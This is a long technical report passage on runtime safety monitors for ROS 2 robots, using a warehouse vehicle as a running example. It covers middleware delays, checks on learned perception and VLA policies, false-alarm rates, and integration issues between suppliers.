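Overload is still a problem because the new executor's events queue has no size limit and can keep growing if the process falls behind. The messages stay in the middleware, whose queue does have a limit, so an event can outlast the message that caused it. Each type of events queue can handle this case in its own way, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Class EventsQueue* page.

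In August 2026, *Proposal*, a post on the developers' forum, listed seven executors across the C++ and Python libraries. It proposes making the new one the default after at least one change to stop the unlimited growth. The round-based executors would be deprecated in the 2027 release and removed by the one after. Until the default changes, spin() still uses the single-threaded executor. The documentation describes both that executor and the multi-threaded one as "not suitable for real-time applications".

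Handling messages in order of arrival is fairer than the old order, but a velocity command still waits behind a log message that came first. Bell and colleagues replaced the events queue with two queues that take priorities into account. They proved that on a single processor this produces the same schedule as a conventional fixed-priority scheduler, for which engineers already have timing analyses. Their method needs a transport that delivers the newest message first, which the standard ROS 2 transports don't do yet.

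Researchers have built many other executors with priorities or deadlines. Casini and colleagues list nine public code repositories, several of which target releases as old as Foxy. A company that adopts one for a product would probably have to maintain it itself.

*ROS2 "State of the Events Executors"* compared the two event-based designs before Lyrical came out. Average delays were very similar, but the longest delays differed greatly. A monitor's worst case depends on the longest delays, but these were measured in only a few runs on a lightly loaded laptop. In ten-minute tests of ordinary topics, memory use rose slowly with all four executors tested, old and new. A warehouse monitor may run for weeks, so its supplier should test for far longer than ten minutes.

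### Delay in the transport

The delay table leaves out the time that messages spend between nodes. Klüner, Hegerath and colleagues (2025), in *Automotive Middleware Performance*, measured it on four small computers with gigabit Ethernet. They tested Fast DDS and Zenoh directly, without ROS 2 on top. These are their median delays, with the maximum in brackets, for one sender and one receiver on "best effort" delivery:

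| Message and route | Fast DDS | Zenoh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kB, same computer | 0.09 ms (0.19) | 0.13 ms (0.28) |
| 1 kB, between computers | 0.49 ms (0.57) | 3.17 ms (3.25) |
| 4 MB, same computer | 1.7 ms (2.0) | 3.8 ms (4.2) |
| 4 MB, between computers | 35 ms (42) | 39 ms (44) |

Velocity commands and lists of people are small, so on one computer the transport adds well under a millimetre to the vehicle's path. Images are larger, and a gigabit cable needs 32 milliseconds to carry 4 megabytes. That transfer time accounts for most of the delay in the last row, and no middleware can avoid it.

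A monitor adds a receiver, which can affect delay more than the choice of middleware does. With "reliable" delivery on Fast DDS, small messages at 200 Hz took a median of 0.6 milliseconds to reach one other computer. With receivers on three other computers, the median was 178 milliseconds, long enough for the warehouse vehicle to travel 27 centimetres. Klüner and colleagues reproduced the jump but consider their results on delivery settings inconclusive. In the same layout, 10 kB messages at 20 Hz, which are closer to the vehicle's commands, took only 1.9 milliseconds. A supplier should measure the robot's own traffic before and after connecting the monitor.

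Fast DDS in its default configuration also failed completely in some set-ups with 4 MB messages. When three computers sent them to a fourth, none arrived. Even at the lower of the two rates tested, 20 messages a second from each sender, the senders produced about 1.9 gigabits a second, nearly twice what the receiver's cable can carry. Some loss or delay was inevitable, but Zenoh still delivered some messages. Lower rates or smaller messages solved the problem.

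Even a monitor that only observes can slow down the robot, depending on the sender's settings. In Fast DDS's synchronous mode, a callback that publishes a message waits while the middleware sends it. Casini and colleagues describe this wait as lasting until all subscribers have received the message, so adding a monitor as a subscriber could lengthen the planner's callback. In asynchronous mode, a separate thread sends the message, so the callback finishes sooner, but the message may leave later.

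Wireless links make a firm time limit much harder to justify, because each attempt to resend a lost packet takes time. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) models this process, and its predictions closely matched experiments in 270 scenarios. The model gives the probabilities of different delays, but the response-time analyses need a maximum delay. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states that reliability is the only one of the main DDS settings that enforces how messages are delivered.

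A company may still want to run its monitor on a remote server, for instance to supervise a whole fleet. *ROS2 Connect* (2026) compares its new relay for such connections with Zenoh, eProsima's DDS Router and a web-based bridge, and reports that the relay had the lowest average round-trip delay. Large messages could temporarily hold up others on the connection, so stop requests that shared it with camera images could arrive late. A remote monitor is therefore better suited to slower decisions, such as taking a vehicle out of service.

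### When the monitor is late

If a monitor only observes messages, a late verdict comes after the robot has acted. A slow check by a monitor that intercepts commands delays those commands, which can disturb the robot even when no rule is broken.

The wheel controller on the warehouse vehicle brakes if it receives no command for 75 milliseconds. The planner sends a command every 50 milliseconds, but the monitor may forward one almost immediately and delay the next by 60 milliseconds. The controller would then go nearly 110 milliseconds without a command and brake unnecessarily. The developers could raise the deadline to 110 milliseconds, but the vehicle would then travel about 5 centimetres further before braking if the planner or monitor failed. Alternatively, they could handle commands in a separate executor. If a check then takes at most 8 milliseconds, the gap stays below 58 milliseconds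 and the original deadline works.

A backlog is more dangerous than a single late command. Suppose Linux gives the processor to other programs for half a second and ten commands pile up. The default executor then passes them on oldest first, one every 30 milliseconds, while new ones arrive every 50. It needs about three quarters of a second to catch up, and meanwhile the vehicle follows commands meant for positions it has already left. The monitor may accept all of them, since each is within the speed limit.

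A queue length of one prevents this, because the middleware then keeps only the newest command. The lists of people may need a longer queue, because a rule that requires three detections in a row needs all three lists. But a queue of ten lists at 10 Hz can hold data up to a second old. The monitor can keep the queue short and check when the camera took each image.

That timestamp also lets the monitor respond to delays elsewhere. Even with a 60-millisecond delay in the monitor's executor, each list's image should be less than 240 milliseconds old when a newer list replaces it. The monitor could therefore send a stop whenever its latest image is more than 250 milliseconds old. This would catch the detector that processes images from half a second ago, as long as the computers' clocks agree.

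A monitor that has stopped running cannot perform this or any other check, because its timers depend on the same executor and thread as its rules. The only remaining safeguard is the wheel controller's deadline, which works only if the controller has its own processor time.

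## What a monitor can know about learned perception and planning

When the warehouse vehicle's detector misses someone in the aisle, it publishes an empty list of detections that passes every check on form and timing, so a monitor needs evidence from another source to catch the error. The available evidence depends on what else the robot's maker publishes on ROS 2 topics.

### What a detection message contains

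ROS's standard message for an object found in an image, *Detection2D*, holds a header, a list of possible classes, a bounding box and an optional ID that should stay the same when the detector finds the same object again. It does not include the image, so a monitor that checks detections against images also has to subscribe to the camera topic and match the two by timestamp.

Each possible class comes with a number called score, which ROS's *ObjectHypothesis* definition describes as a "probability or confidence value", by convention between 0 and 1. If the score is a probability, about 80% of detections scored 0.8 should be correct. A network's confidence of 0.8 implies no particular rate, and the message has no field to indicate which kind of value the sender used. ROS's *ObjectClassification* does define its value as a probability, but it is a different message with its own class numbers,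 so a monitor needs separate code to read it.

Scores cannot reveal a missed person, because only objects in the list have scores. A sender may also leave out weak candidates. ROS's *Classification* definition, for example, lets it drop classes below a user-set threshold. If the vehicle's detector gives a person 0.45 and its threshold is 0.5, its list is empty, just as it would be if the aisle were clear. The maker could easily give a monitor these weaker detections by publishing a second list with a much lower threshold.

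The confidence scores that do reach the monitor can be misleading. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether low confidence predicts that a detector has missed something. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. An alarm score derived from the highest confidence in each frame got 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain many other objects, one of which is usually detected with high confidence.

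### Physics and consistency over time

A monitor can reject physically impossible detections. If a person's position jumps three metres between two of the vehicle's detection lists 0.1 seconds apart, the person would have had to move at 30 m/s. This check needs distances, timestamps and a way to match people across lists. The standard 2D detection message gives a box in the image instead of a distance, and its ID field may be empty, so the monitor may need depth data and its own matching code.

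Someone two metres ahead of the vehicle can't normally leave the camera's view in a tenth of a second, so a sudden disappearance from the detector's output suggests that the detector has failed. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) turned this idea into a rule for a car. An object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while it stays in that area. Their tool generates a ROS 2 node from such a rule.

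In tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the widely used detector YOLOv4, the monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In another 100, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed to meet the requirement in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one scenario, the car turned into low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

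In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a true pedestrian must never be labeled "statue". A simulator can check this rule because it has the true identity of every object, but a robot in service does not. The original rule applies only after the detector has classified something as a pedestrian, so it cannot help someone the detector never finds.

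Although there were no false alarms, Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a warehouse vehicle that makes 200 drives a day would make about seven false stops a day.

The 90% rule also allows long gaps in detection. If a person is in view for ten seconds, the vehicle's detector publishes 100 lists, and it may leave the person out of ten in a row without breaking the rule. During that one-second gap, the vehicle travels 1.5 metres, twice its braking distance. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found in car-following simulations that raising the detection frequency above about 75% did not further reduce collisions, and that the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. A limit on the longest gap is therefore a better rule than a minimum percentage.

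### Comparing the camera with a laser

A laser sensor gives the monitor evidence that does not come from the camera. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A ROS Adapter for RTLola*, flew such a monitor on an uncrewed aircraft, a hexacopter with a maximum take-off weight of 15.5 kg. A neural network searched camera images for people near a landing site, with mannequins in place of people. The network sometimes reported a person where there was none, and the monitor's job was to reject those detections. It worked as follows:

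1. The network processed about three images a second and drew a box around each person it found.
2. A conventional image-processing program looked for blobs, or compact shapes, in depth images from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It ran about 20 times a second and published each blob's position and radius on a topic.
3. The monitor converted the blobs to camera coordinates and kept each one for 200 milliseconds, which covers about four depth images.
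4. The network's program sent each box to the monitor as a service request. The monitor confirmed the box if a recent blob lay inside it.
5. The ground station showed confirmed boxes in cyan and rejected ones in pink.

The adapter generated the code that connected this RTLola rule to ROS 2. Baumeister and colleagues show one false detection that the monitor rejected, but they give no error rates. Their conversion between lidar and camera coordinates is valid only within a limited range of altitudes. The adapter ignores message fields that contain lists of unlimited length. The standard detection message stores its classes and scores in such a list, so the adapter could not read them. For the flight, the researchers avoided this problem by sending one box per request.

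This monitor cannot find a person the detector missed, because without a box there is no request to check. On the warehouse vehicle, deleting every unconfirmed detection could add a danger, because the monitor would also delete a real person whom the laser had failed to pick up. It would be safer to label the detection as doubtful and have the vehicle slow down anyway.

The developers could reverse the check and look for a box around every object the laser finds. But most objects in a warehouse are shelves and pallets, so this monitor would raise alarms constantly unless it could tell people from pallets, which is the detector's job. Alternatively, the vehicle could slow down for anything in its path.

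### When two detectors make the same mistake

A robot without a laser could run a second neural network on the camera images and compare the results. This helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often this happens on images from the CARLA simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors.

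The detector YOLOv8n was wrong on 19% of objects by itself. YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, a second detector with a different design, were both wrong on 9.6%. The results imply that this figure would have been only about 3.4% if the two had failed independently. Even with five different detectors, all five were wrong on 4.4% of objects.

Detectors with similar designs shared more errors. YOLOv8n and its relative YOLOv11n were both wrong about 14.5% of objects, compared with 7.1% for the best pair, FCOS and SSD. A single detector run on five cameras mounted within 60 centimetres of the car's centre line was wrong about 9.7% of objects in all five views.

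By these figures, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever YOLOv8n and RT-DETR disagreed would do so for about 18% of objects, and would raise no alarm for the 9.6% that both got wrong. The percentages come from one simulated town and may be quite different in a warehouse.

Shared errors can have causes outside the networks. Two detectors on one camera both fail when glare saturates it. Using a camera and a lidar avoids that problem, but both sensors depend on the robot's clock and on the position data that relates one sensor's view to the other's. A monitor that gets its input from the module it checks also shares that module's errors, and this is the easiest shared failure to overlook. The earlier rule about slowing down near people has this flaw if `person_distance` comes from the detector's own list.

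### Unfamiliar images and internal signals

Neural networks often perform worse on images unlike those they trained on, so another approach is to look for unfamiliar input. The usual method records a network's typical activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to its output, during training. It raises an alarm when the activations for a new image are far from these. The standard detection messages have no field for activations, but a monitor with access to the camera topic can run its own network and use that network's activations instead.

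In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested several such monitors on 2,693 ordinary photographs of people. Their detector, a version of YOLOv8, found 64.3% of the people. Each monitor then rejected the photographs it rated unsafe, at a setting meant to reject 5% of the safe ones by mistake. With three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar input, the share of people found in the remaining photographs rose to at most 65.5%. These methods helped little because the detector often misses people in ordinary photographs.

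The researchers' own monitor, KGFP, raised the share to 84.5%. They trained it on the detector's successes and failures, and it compares the detector's activations with the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, for the same image. A simpler monitor trained on the same examples but using only DINO's output reached 69.1%. An outside supplier could build the simpler version from the camera topic and examples of the detector's failures, but most of the improvement required the detector's activations.

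KGFP would still be hard to use on the warehouse vehicle. The detector still misses about one person in six in the images KGFP accepts. At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. Performance also fell in bad weather, where the monitor raised the share of people found only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

Yatbaz and colleagues worked with a lidar-based detector and recordings from real cars. Their monitor, TRIM, uses activations from several successive frames, because problems such as a person disappearing behind a parked car develop over time. In the test data, the detector missed at least one road user ahead of the car in 15% of frames.

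TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, against 0.686 for a single-frame version. To catch 95% of the failures, it would raise false alarms on 76% of the good frames. Per 1,000 frames, that is about 145 correct alarms and 640 false ones. The researchers therefore present TRIM as a supporting signal, not a safety mechanism on its own.

ROS 2 topics have enough bandwidth to carry a summary of a detector's activations. The best version of TRIM summarizes them in 1,920 numbers per frame, which take up less than 8 kilobytes, far less than a camera image. But the detector's developer has to extract and publish them, and a monitor trained on one network's activations would need retraining for another.

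### False alarms at ten checks a second

A small error rate per check produces many false alarms because the monitor checks so often. At 10 Hz it performs 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of them produce a false alarm and each alarm stops the vehicle, it stops 36 times an hour. Staff would probably switch such a monitor off.

The common remedy is to require three alarms in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, so the vehicle would make one false stop in about three years of continuous driving. But the third alarm comes 200 milliseconds after the first, by which time the vehicle has travelled another 0.30 metres.

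Errors in successive images are rarely independent. A reflection that looks like an obstacle in one image will probably still be there in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that standard tracking methods assume independent detections, although detections close together in time are highly correlated. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the share of checks that produce a false alarm, and q the chance that one false alarm follows directly after another. If each unbroken run of alarms causes one stop, then:

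```
stops per hour, one alarm needed   = 36,000 × p × (1 − q)
stops per hour, three in a row     = 36,000 × p × (1 − q) × q²
```

With p at 0.1%, the results are:

| Chance that a false alarm repeats (q) | False stops per hour, one alarm needed | False stops per hour, three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 36 | 0.00004 |
| 50% | 18 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.9 |

With independent errors, the three-alarm rule cuts false stops by a factor of a million. At 50% it cuts them by a factor of four, and at 90% it barely reduces them, although the vehicle still loses the 0.30 metres. A supplier therefore has to measure on recorded drives how long false alarms last as well as how often they occur, and should do so separately for different conditions. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, warns that the relation between single-frame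 errors and sequences of errors can change with conditions such as rain.

A graded response makes waiting for confirmation less risky. The vehicle could start braking at the first alarm and continue to a full stop only if the next two checks also raise alarms. By the third alarm, it would have slowed from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s. If the first alarm was false, the vehicle would lose little time.

Suppliers can also limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole drive instead of a single check. At 0.1% per check, a one-minute drive has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors are independent. The method in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) accumulates evidence over time to check a learned barrier certificate, a function meant to show that the robot will stay within safe states. As long as the certificate is valid, the chance of any alarm during the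 run stays below the chosen limit.

### Limits on each command

Planners are easier to check than detectors when the rule concerns speed, force or distance, because the check doesn't depend on how the planner chose a command. The velocity message contains the speed but not the force, so a force limit for a robot arm requires a topic with measured forces or motor currents. A collision check needs distance measurements and the robot's outline.

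The navigation package Nav2 includes an intercepting monitor of this kind. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor* page, it filters the velocity commands that come out of the navigation controller. It uses data directly from laser scanners, depth sensors or sonar and bypasses the map and the planner, so an error in either does not affect it. The developer defines zones around the robot, and Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* page lists four responses when sensor points fall inside one:

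- "Stop" halts the robot until the zone is clear.
- "Slowdown" reduces its speed by a set ratio.
- "Limit" caps its linear and turning speeds.
- "Approach" estimates the time to a collision and slows the robot to keep that time above a set minimum.

When several zones apply, the strictest response takes effect. If the minimum time to collision is two seconds and an obstacle is 1.5 metres ahead, the "approach" response would limit the warehouse vehicle to 0.75 m/s.

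This monitor would respond to the person the neural network missed, provided that at least `min_points` laser points hit them. Choosing that threshold involves the same trade-off as the three-alarm rule. If a scanner measures 360 points in a full circle, neighbouring points are 3.5 centimetres apart at a distance of two metres, so a leg 12 centimetres wide produces about three points. Setting `min_points` to four would filter out more dust and stray readings, but also the leg.

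The monitor responds to a pallet as it does to a person, so the vehicle may crawl through narrow aisles. The monitor computes quickly enough. Nav2's reported processing times are about 5 milliseconds for a 360-point laser scan and up to 21 milliseconds for a cloud of 24,000 points, and the vehicle travels at most 3 centimetres in that time. But the program runs on an ordinary processor, accepts any sensor and, according to its documentation, does not provide hard real-time safety certification.

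### Goals that break no limit

If a vehicle is ordered to shelf 14 and its planner takes it to shelf 41, it may still keep to every speed limit and avoid every obstacle. The monitor can detect this mistake if it receives both the order and the planner's goal. In ROS 2 the goal of a drive is normally sent as an action request, so the monitor can compare the goal's coordinates with those of the shelf in the order.

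Some planners expose much more of their reasoning to checks. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) reviews systems in which every skill, such as driving or grasping, has a written model of its effects and often of the conditions it needs. The planner searches for a sequence of skills that reaches the goal. A monitor could check that sequence before the robot moves and reject a plan that opens the gripper anywhere except at shelf 14.

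Wertheim and Brafman argue that such a model can serve as a kind of certificate for the skill. They also acknowledge that the models are hard to write and may not capture everything that matters in the real world. If the model omits that wet boxes slip, for instance, a monitor that uses the same model will approve the same bad plan.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) provide no such plan to inspect. A VLA is a neural network that receives camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current state, and directly outputs movements. If the instruction is to pick up the milk and the arm reaches smoothly for the juice, its speed, force and distance from obstacles may all be normal, and a monitor cannot tell from a single command that the arm is heading for the wrong carton.

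### Failure detectors for learned policies

Researchers have built many monitors that try to predict VLA failures. They differ in the data they need. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that consistency checks use the policy's outputs, progress monitors have to understand the task, and predictive monitors depend on a learned model of how the world will change. Other monitors use the policy's activations.

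*SAFE* (2025) is a well-known detector of this last type. It computes a failure score from the activations of the policy's final layer. Its developers trained it on successful and failed runs, labelled only by outcome. They found that activations during failures resemble each other across tasks, so the detector can work on tasks it has not seen. On new tasks in three simulated set-ups, its simpler version reached an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a check that used only the consistency of the policy's actions. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) also trains a lightweight monitor on a policy's activations.

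An outside supplier can more easily use the actions. Many VLAs output a chunk of future actions at a time, carry out the first part and then compute a new chunk. Two successive chunks therefore overlap, and a large difference between them shows that the policy keeps changing its plan. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, calculate this difference as follows:

```
H = number of actions in a chunk
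s = number carried out before the next chunk
D = number of values in each action

TCE = (sum of squared differences over the H − s shared steps) / ((H − s) × D)
```

ActProbe combines this number with the overall size of the planned movements and the text of the task. Each check takes about 3 milliseconds. ActProbe averaged an AUROC of 0.758 across nine comparisons, using only the first quarter of each simulated run. That was 4.6 percentage points above the best version of *SAFE*, and the advantage grew to 9 points on new tasks.

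ActProbe did much worse on a real robot. The researchers trained it on a simulated arm and applied it without changes to a humanoid robot that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton. It was right in 11 of 24 runs, while random guessing would average 12. *SAFE* was right in only five runs, and another action-based check in one.

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combine the two types of data. One half of their monitor compares overlapping action chunks, and the other measures how unusual the last-layer activations are. They tested both halves on six real tasks with two policies. For one policy, the action half did better when the robot handled blocks or cups, and the activation half did better when the robot worked with a drawer. The activation half can also raise an alarm while the robot is still moving smoothly, which matters when an arm reaches steadily for the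 wrong carton.

Both action-based methods need the whole chunk. If the policy's node publishes only the next motor command, the rest of the plan never reaches a topic, and the monitor has nothing to compare.

A monitor can also judge progress from camera images. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a general vision-language model about one image per second, along with the task description, time limit and elapsed time, and asks whether the robot is still making progress or will fail. This might catch the wrong carton, but the warehouse vehicle travels 1.5 metres between images, so the method is better suited to slow work with an arm. The vision-language model may also make some of the same errors as the policy, because developers usually build VLAs from vision-language models.

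The data requirements of these detectors compare as follows:

| Detector | What it reads | Can an outside monitor get this from topics? |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* and *Progress Probes P^2* | The policy's activations | Only if the policy's developer publishes them |
| VLA-FAIL, by Seligmann and colleagues | Overlapping action chunks and last-layer activations | The chunks, if the policy publishes them whole |
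| ActProbe, by Huang and colleagues | Overlapping action chunks and the task text | Yes, if the policy publishes whole chunks and the task text |
| The judge in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* | Camera images, the task text and the time elapsed | Yes, if the robot publishes images and the task text |

### Whether an alarm comes in time to help

*RESCUE* (2026) evaluates whether acting on the alarms of VLA monitors helps. It compares the time of each alarm with the last point at which the robot could have recovered. For every monitor it tested, the alarm came too late in more than half of the episodes where both times could be determined.

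*RESCUE* also found a flaw in how researchers usually evaluate these monitors. Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so a score that just rises with time appears to predict failure. One monitor measured how long the robot had gone without progress, and its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 after a correction for run length. High AUROC values from comparisons without this correction may be inflated.

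Some systems do help robots recover from failures. *RoboMonitor* (2026) connects its monitor to a program that can repeat or correct a step. On a real robot that packed reels, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. It triggered no false recoveries in 40 runs. Each check took up to 200 milliseconds, which is acceptable for packing, but the warehouse vehicle would travel another 0.30 metres in that time.

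False alarms can increase sharply once a robot is in service. Many of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses scores from a set of successful runs to guarantee that at most a chosen share of future successful runs will trigger an alarm. The guarantee holds only if those future runs resemble the ones used for calibration. In *RESCUE*, a monitor similar to *SAFE* with a 5% target produced false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) updates its monitor during use and kept the false alarm rate at 8–9% in most tests, but the rate rose to 19–37% when several kinds of change compounded and failures became common.

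Calibration also takes a lot of data. With n successful runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that the standard method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). For five runs that is about 17%, which is why *Streaming Failure Forecasting* could not set a 10% threshold with the five it had on a real robot. A supplier who wants to promise at most one false alarm per 1,000 successful drives needs at least 999 successful drives for calibration, under the conditions the customer will drive in.

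## Using one supplier's monitor on another's robot

Suppose a supplier has built a good monitor for its own robots and wants to sell it to the maker of the warehouse vehicle. The two companies share little besides ROS 2. Any information the monitor needs must come from a standard or from someone who knows the vehicle.

The Supervisor, a commercial intercepting monitor from 3Laws, shows how much that involves. It steers a robot around obstacles, where many other monitors only slow or stop it. Nav2's tutorial *Enhanced Safety for Nav2 using 3Laws Supervisor* covers the whole installation. 3Laws sponsored the tutorial, so the tutorial's praise for the product deserves some caution, but its list of settings is a good guide to what the two sides must agree on.

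### Release and transport

The installer needs to know the robot's ROS release, processor type and Ubuntu version. A monitor built for one release may not communicate with a robot on another. In the forum thread *ROS2 Inter-distro Communication Issue*, one participant describes communication between releases as a future design goal. In another thread, *Incompatability between distributions*, a user asks for a warning at build or launch time when releases don't match. Within a release, different DDS products mostly work together, but services have long been an exception. This affects any monitor that checks action goals, because each ROS 2 action uses three services.

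A supplier also has to keep up with different versions of the same transport. RTI's *Release Notes* (2026) pair each ROS 2 release with one tested version of its DDS product, Connext: 6.0.1 for Humble and Jazzy, 7.3.0 for Kilted and 7.7.0 for Lyrical. A supplier with Connext customers on all four releases therefore has to test against three versions.

The Zenoh transport caused a worse problem. In version 0.2.4 for Jazzy, dated April 2025 in the package's changelog, the maintainers changed the format of the attachment, a block of extra data sent with a message. A node using the new format cannot communicate with one on 0.2.3 or earlier, and trying crashes the process, according to the maintainers' announcement, *Wire Breaking Change in rmw_zenoh for ROS 2 Jazzy*. Comparing type hashes does not detect the mismatch, because the message definitions stayed the same.

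The maintainers withdrew version 0.2.4 before its general release, partly because they had not yet warned anyone about the change. Meanwhile, an unrelated fault in the build system left packages for two processor types on different versions. The maintainers then announced the change and released it at the end of June as version 0.2.5. They made the change to improve performance and simplify communication with small embedded computers.

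Users objected to the short notice and the lack of measurements from real systems. One pointed out that a change in the last digit of a version number normally means a harmless update. Another found that the same change was planned for Humble, which the announcement had not mentioned. The maintainers replied that they do not actively maintain or test Humble support, and the change was released there in July. They had, however, described the Jazzy packages as not yet stable from the start. They have committed to keeping the wire format compatible from Kilted onwards.

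A supplier that ships its monitor as a container image, with all libraries frozen inside, could easily have triggered the crash, because the monitor would have stayed on 0.2.3 while the customer's robot moved to 0.2.5. The announcement does not specify which of the two processes crashes. If the planner's process crashes, a monitor that was only supposed to observe has stopped the vehicle.

### Connecting to the command path

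The Supervisor takes velocity commands as TwistStamped messages, which carry a timestamp and a coordinate frame along with the velocities. A planner that publishes plain Twist messages needs a converter. For obstacles that another program has located, the Supervisor accepts only `lll_msgs/ObstacleArray`, a type from 3Laws' package. Someone would therefore have to write a node that converts the warehouse detector's list of people to this type, and that node could also fail or add delay.

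Delivery settings have to be compatible too, and the installer must enter every topic name. In the tutorial's set-up, commands pass through these topics:

```
planner           → /cmd_vel_nav
velocity smoother → /cmd_vel_smoothed
Supervisor        → /cmd_vel_supervised
Collision Monitor → /cmd_vel → wheels
```

A script can fill in many of the names and limits from the robot's Nav2 configuration files. If two files give different values, it can prompt the installer to choose. The Nav2 project still advises checking every entry, and a robot that doesn't use Nav2 has no such files.

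The installation may also require changes to the planner. Some simple path followers abort when an obstacle blocks the path, before the Supervisor can steer around it. Nav2 therefore tells users to switch off collision detection in those path followers. A fault in the Supervisor then matters more, because the planner no longer checks for obstacles. A path follower that never replans also conflicts with the Supervisor. It keeps steering back towards the path, and so into the obstacle, while the Supervisor steers away, and the robot ends up standing still.

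### What the numbers mean

A monitor and a robot can be connected through the same topics and still interpret the numbers differently. ROS Enhancement Proposal (REP) 103, a public design document, sets a convention of metres, seconds and radians, with the x axis pointing forward, but nothing checks that a robot follows it. The Supervisor has "masks" for messages whose fields don't follow the usual ROS frame conventions, but the installer has to know that the robot needs one.

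The installer also enters the robot's shape and the position of each sensor. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's coordinate frame has its origin at the centre, 40 centimetres behind the front bumper. A person two metres straight ahead of the origin is 1.6 metres from the bumper. A rule about people "within two metres" needs to specify which point it measures from, and the supplier may have used a different point on its own robots.

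Cheap laser scanners often return a varying number of readings per scan, so Nav2 recommends turning off the check for the expected number. It also recommends treating readings without a distance as infinitely far away. That avoids needless stops, but a surface that reflects no light back to the scanner would then count as open space.

The Supervisor can work around clock problems by replacing the timestamp on each incoming message with its time of arrival. Nav2 considers this acceptable for a first trial but recommends disabling it for safe operation. On the warehouse vehicle, it would defeat the rule that stops the vehicle when the latest image is more than 250 milliseconds old, because a list based on a half-second-old image would get a new timestamp and pass the check.

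Confidence scores transfer worst, because the detection message doesn't define what they mean. If the supplier set an alarm to sound when scores fall below 0.8, and the new detector typically gives a clearly visible person 0.7, the alarm will sound constantly. The supplier has to recalibrate the alarm using recordings from the customer's detector.

| What must agree | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Bytes on the network | OMG's wire standard for DDS, though ROS 2 doesn't guarantee that different products work together; for Zenoh, the maintainers' commitment |
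| Message type | Shared ROS packages, if both sides use them |
| Delivery settings | DDS defines which settings match, and developers choose the values |
| Topic names | Habit |
| Units and coordinate frames | A ROS convention that nothing enforces |
| Clocks | The robot's own configuration |
| Meaning of a confidence score | Nothing beyond the usual range of 0 to 1 |

The Supervisor's control panel shows a green box for each input it receives and processes, a blue one for data it receives but can't process correctly, and a red one for missing data. A distance measured from the wrong point would still get a green box. The Nav2 project suggests using the panel's small map to check that sensor data appears in the right places around the robot. Placing a cardboard box two metres from the bumper, measured with a tape measure, would be a good second test.

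### Sending back a verdict

An observing monitor has to send another program its findings and the action the robot should take. ROS 2 has no widely used message type for this.

The standard diagnostic message gives a component's name, a level (OK, warning, error or stale), a short text and a list of further values. The level describes only the component's condition, so an error from the camera might mean "stop at once" or "clean the lens tonight", and the receiving program must be written to tell which.

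Fault managers based on vehicle designs keep better records. The developer of ros2_medkit says in the forum thread *Is there a working group for maintaining ROS 2-based robots in industry?* that its fault filtering follows AUTOSAR's design. Its web interface follows SOVD, a diagnostics model from the car industry, so a workshop tool that doesn't support ROS can still read the robot's faults. The developer lists fleet-wide health reports and software updates as unfinished. This kind of fault manager suits technicians who want to know what went wrong last week. It is slow for emergencies because it needs repeated reports to confirm a fault, and other software still has to choose the reaction.

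The closest existing safety message is ROS's *VDA5050SafetyState*. Its two fields report how someone must acknowledge an active emergency stop and whether something has entered the robot's protective field. Both describe what has already happened, and a monitor can't use either to request anything. The message copies part of VDA 5050, an interface between mobile robots and fleet-management software. VDA (2026), the German car industry's association, published version 3.0.0 in March, with sections on orders, zones and robot status.

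In October, ISO (2026) published ISO 21423, an international standard for communication between industrial mobile robots, fleet managers and other equipment such as lifts and automated doors. It does not fill the gap either, because its scope excludes safety requirements.

A verdict message for the warehouse vehicle could be quite small. This one is only an illustration:

```
time      evidence_time   # when the sensor took the reading
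string    monitor_id
string    rule_id         # including the rule's version
duration  time_left       # how soon the reaction must begin
string    reaction        # "limit_speed", "stop", ...
float64   speed_limit     # in m/s, if the reaction needs one
duration  valid_for       # how long the request stands
```

Expressing urgency as a time makes it comparable between suppliers. If someone is standing 1.5 metres ahead and the vehicle needs 0.75 metres to brake, it covers the other 0.75 metres in half a second. From a `time_left` of 0.5 seconds, the receiver can work out that it has time to wait 200 milliseconds for two more alarms, which it couldn't do from a label such as "urgent".

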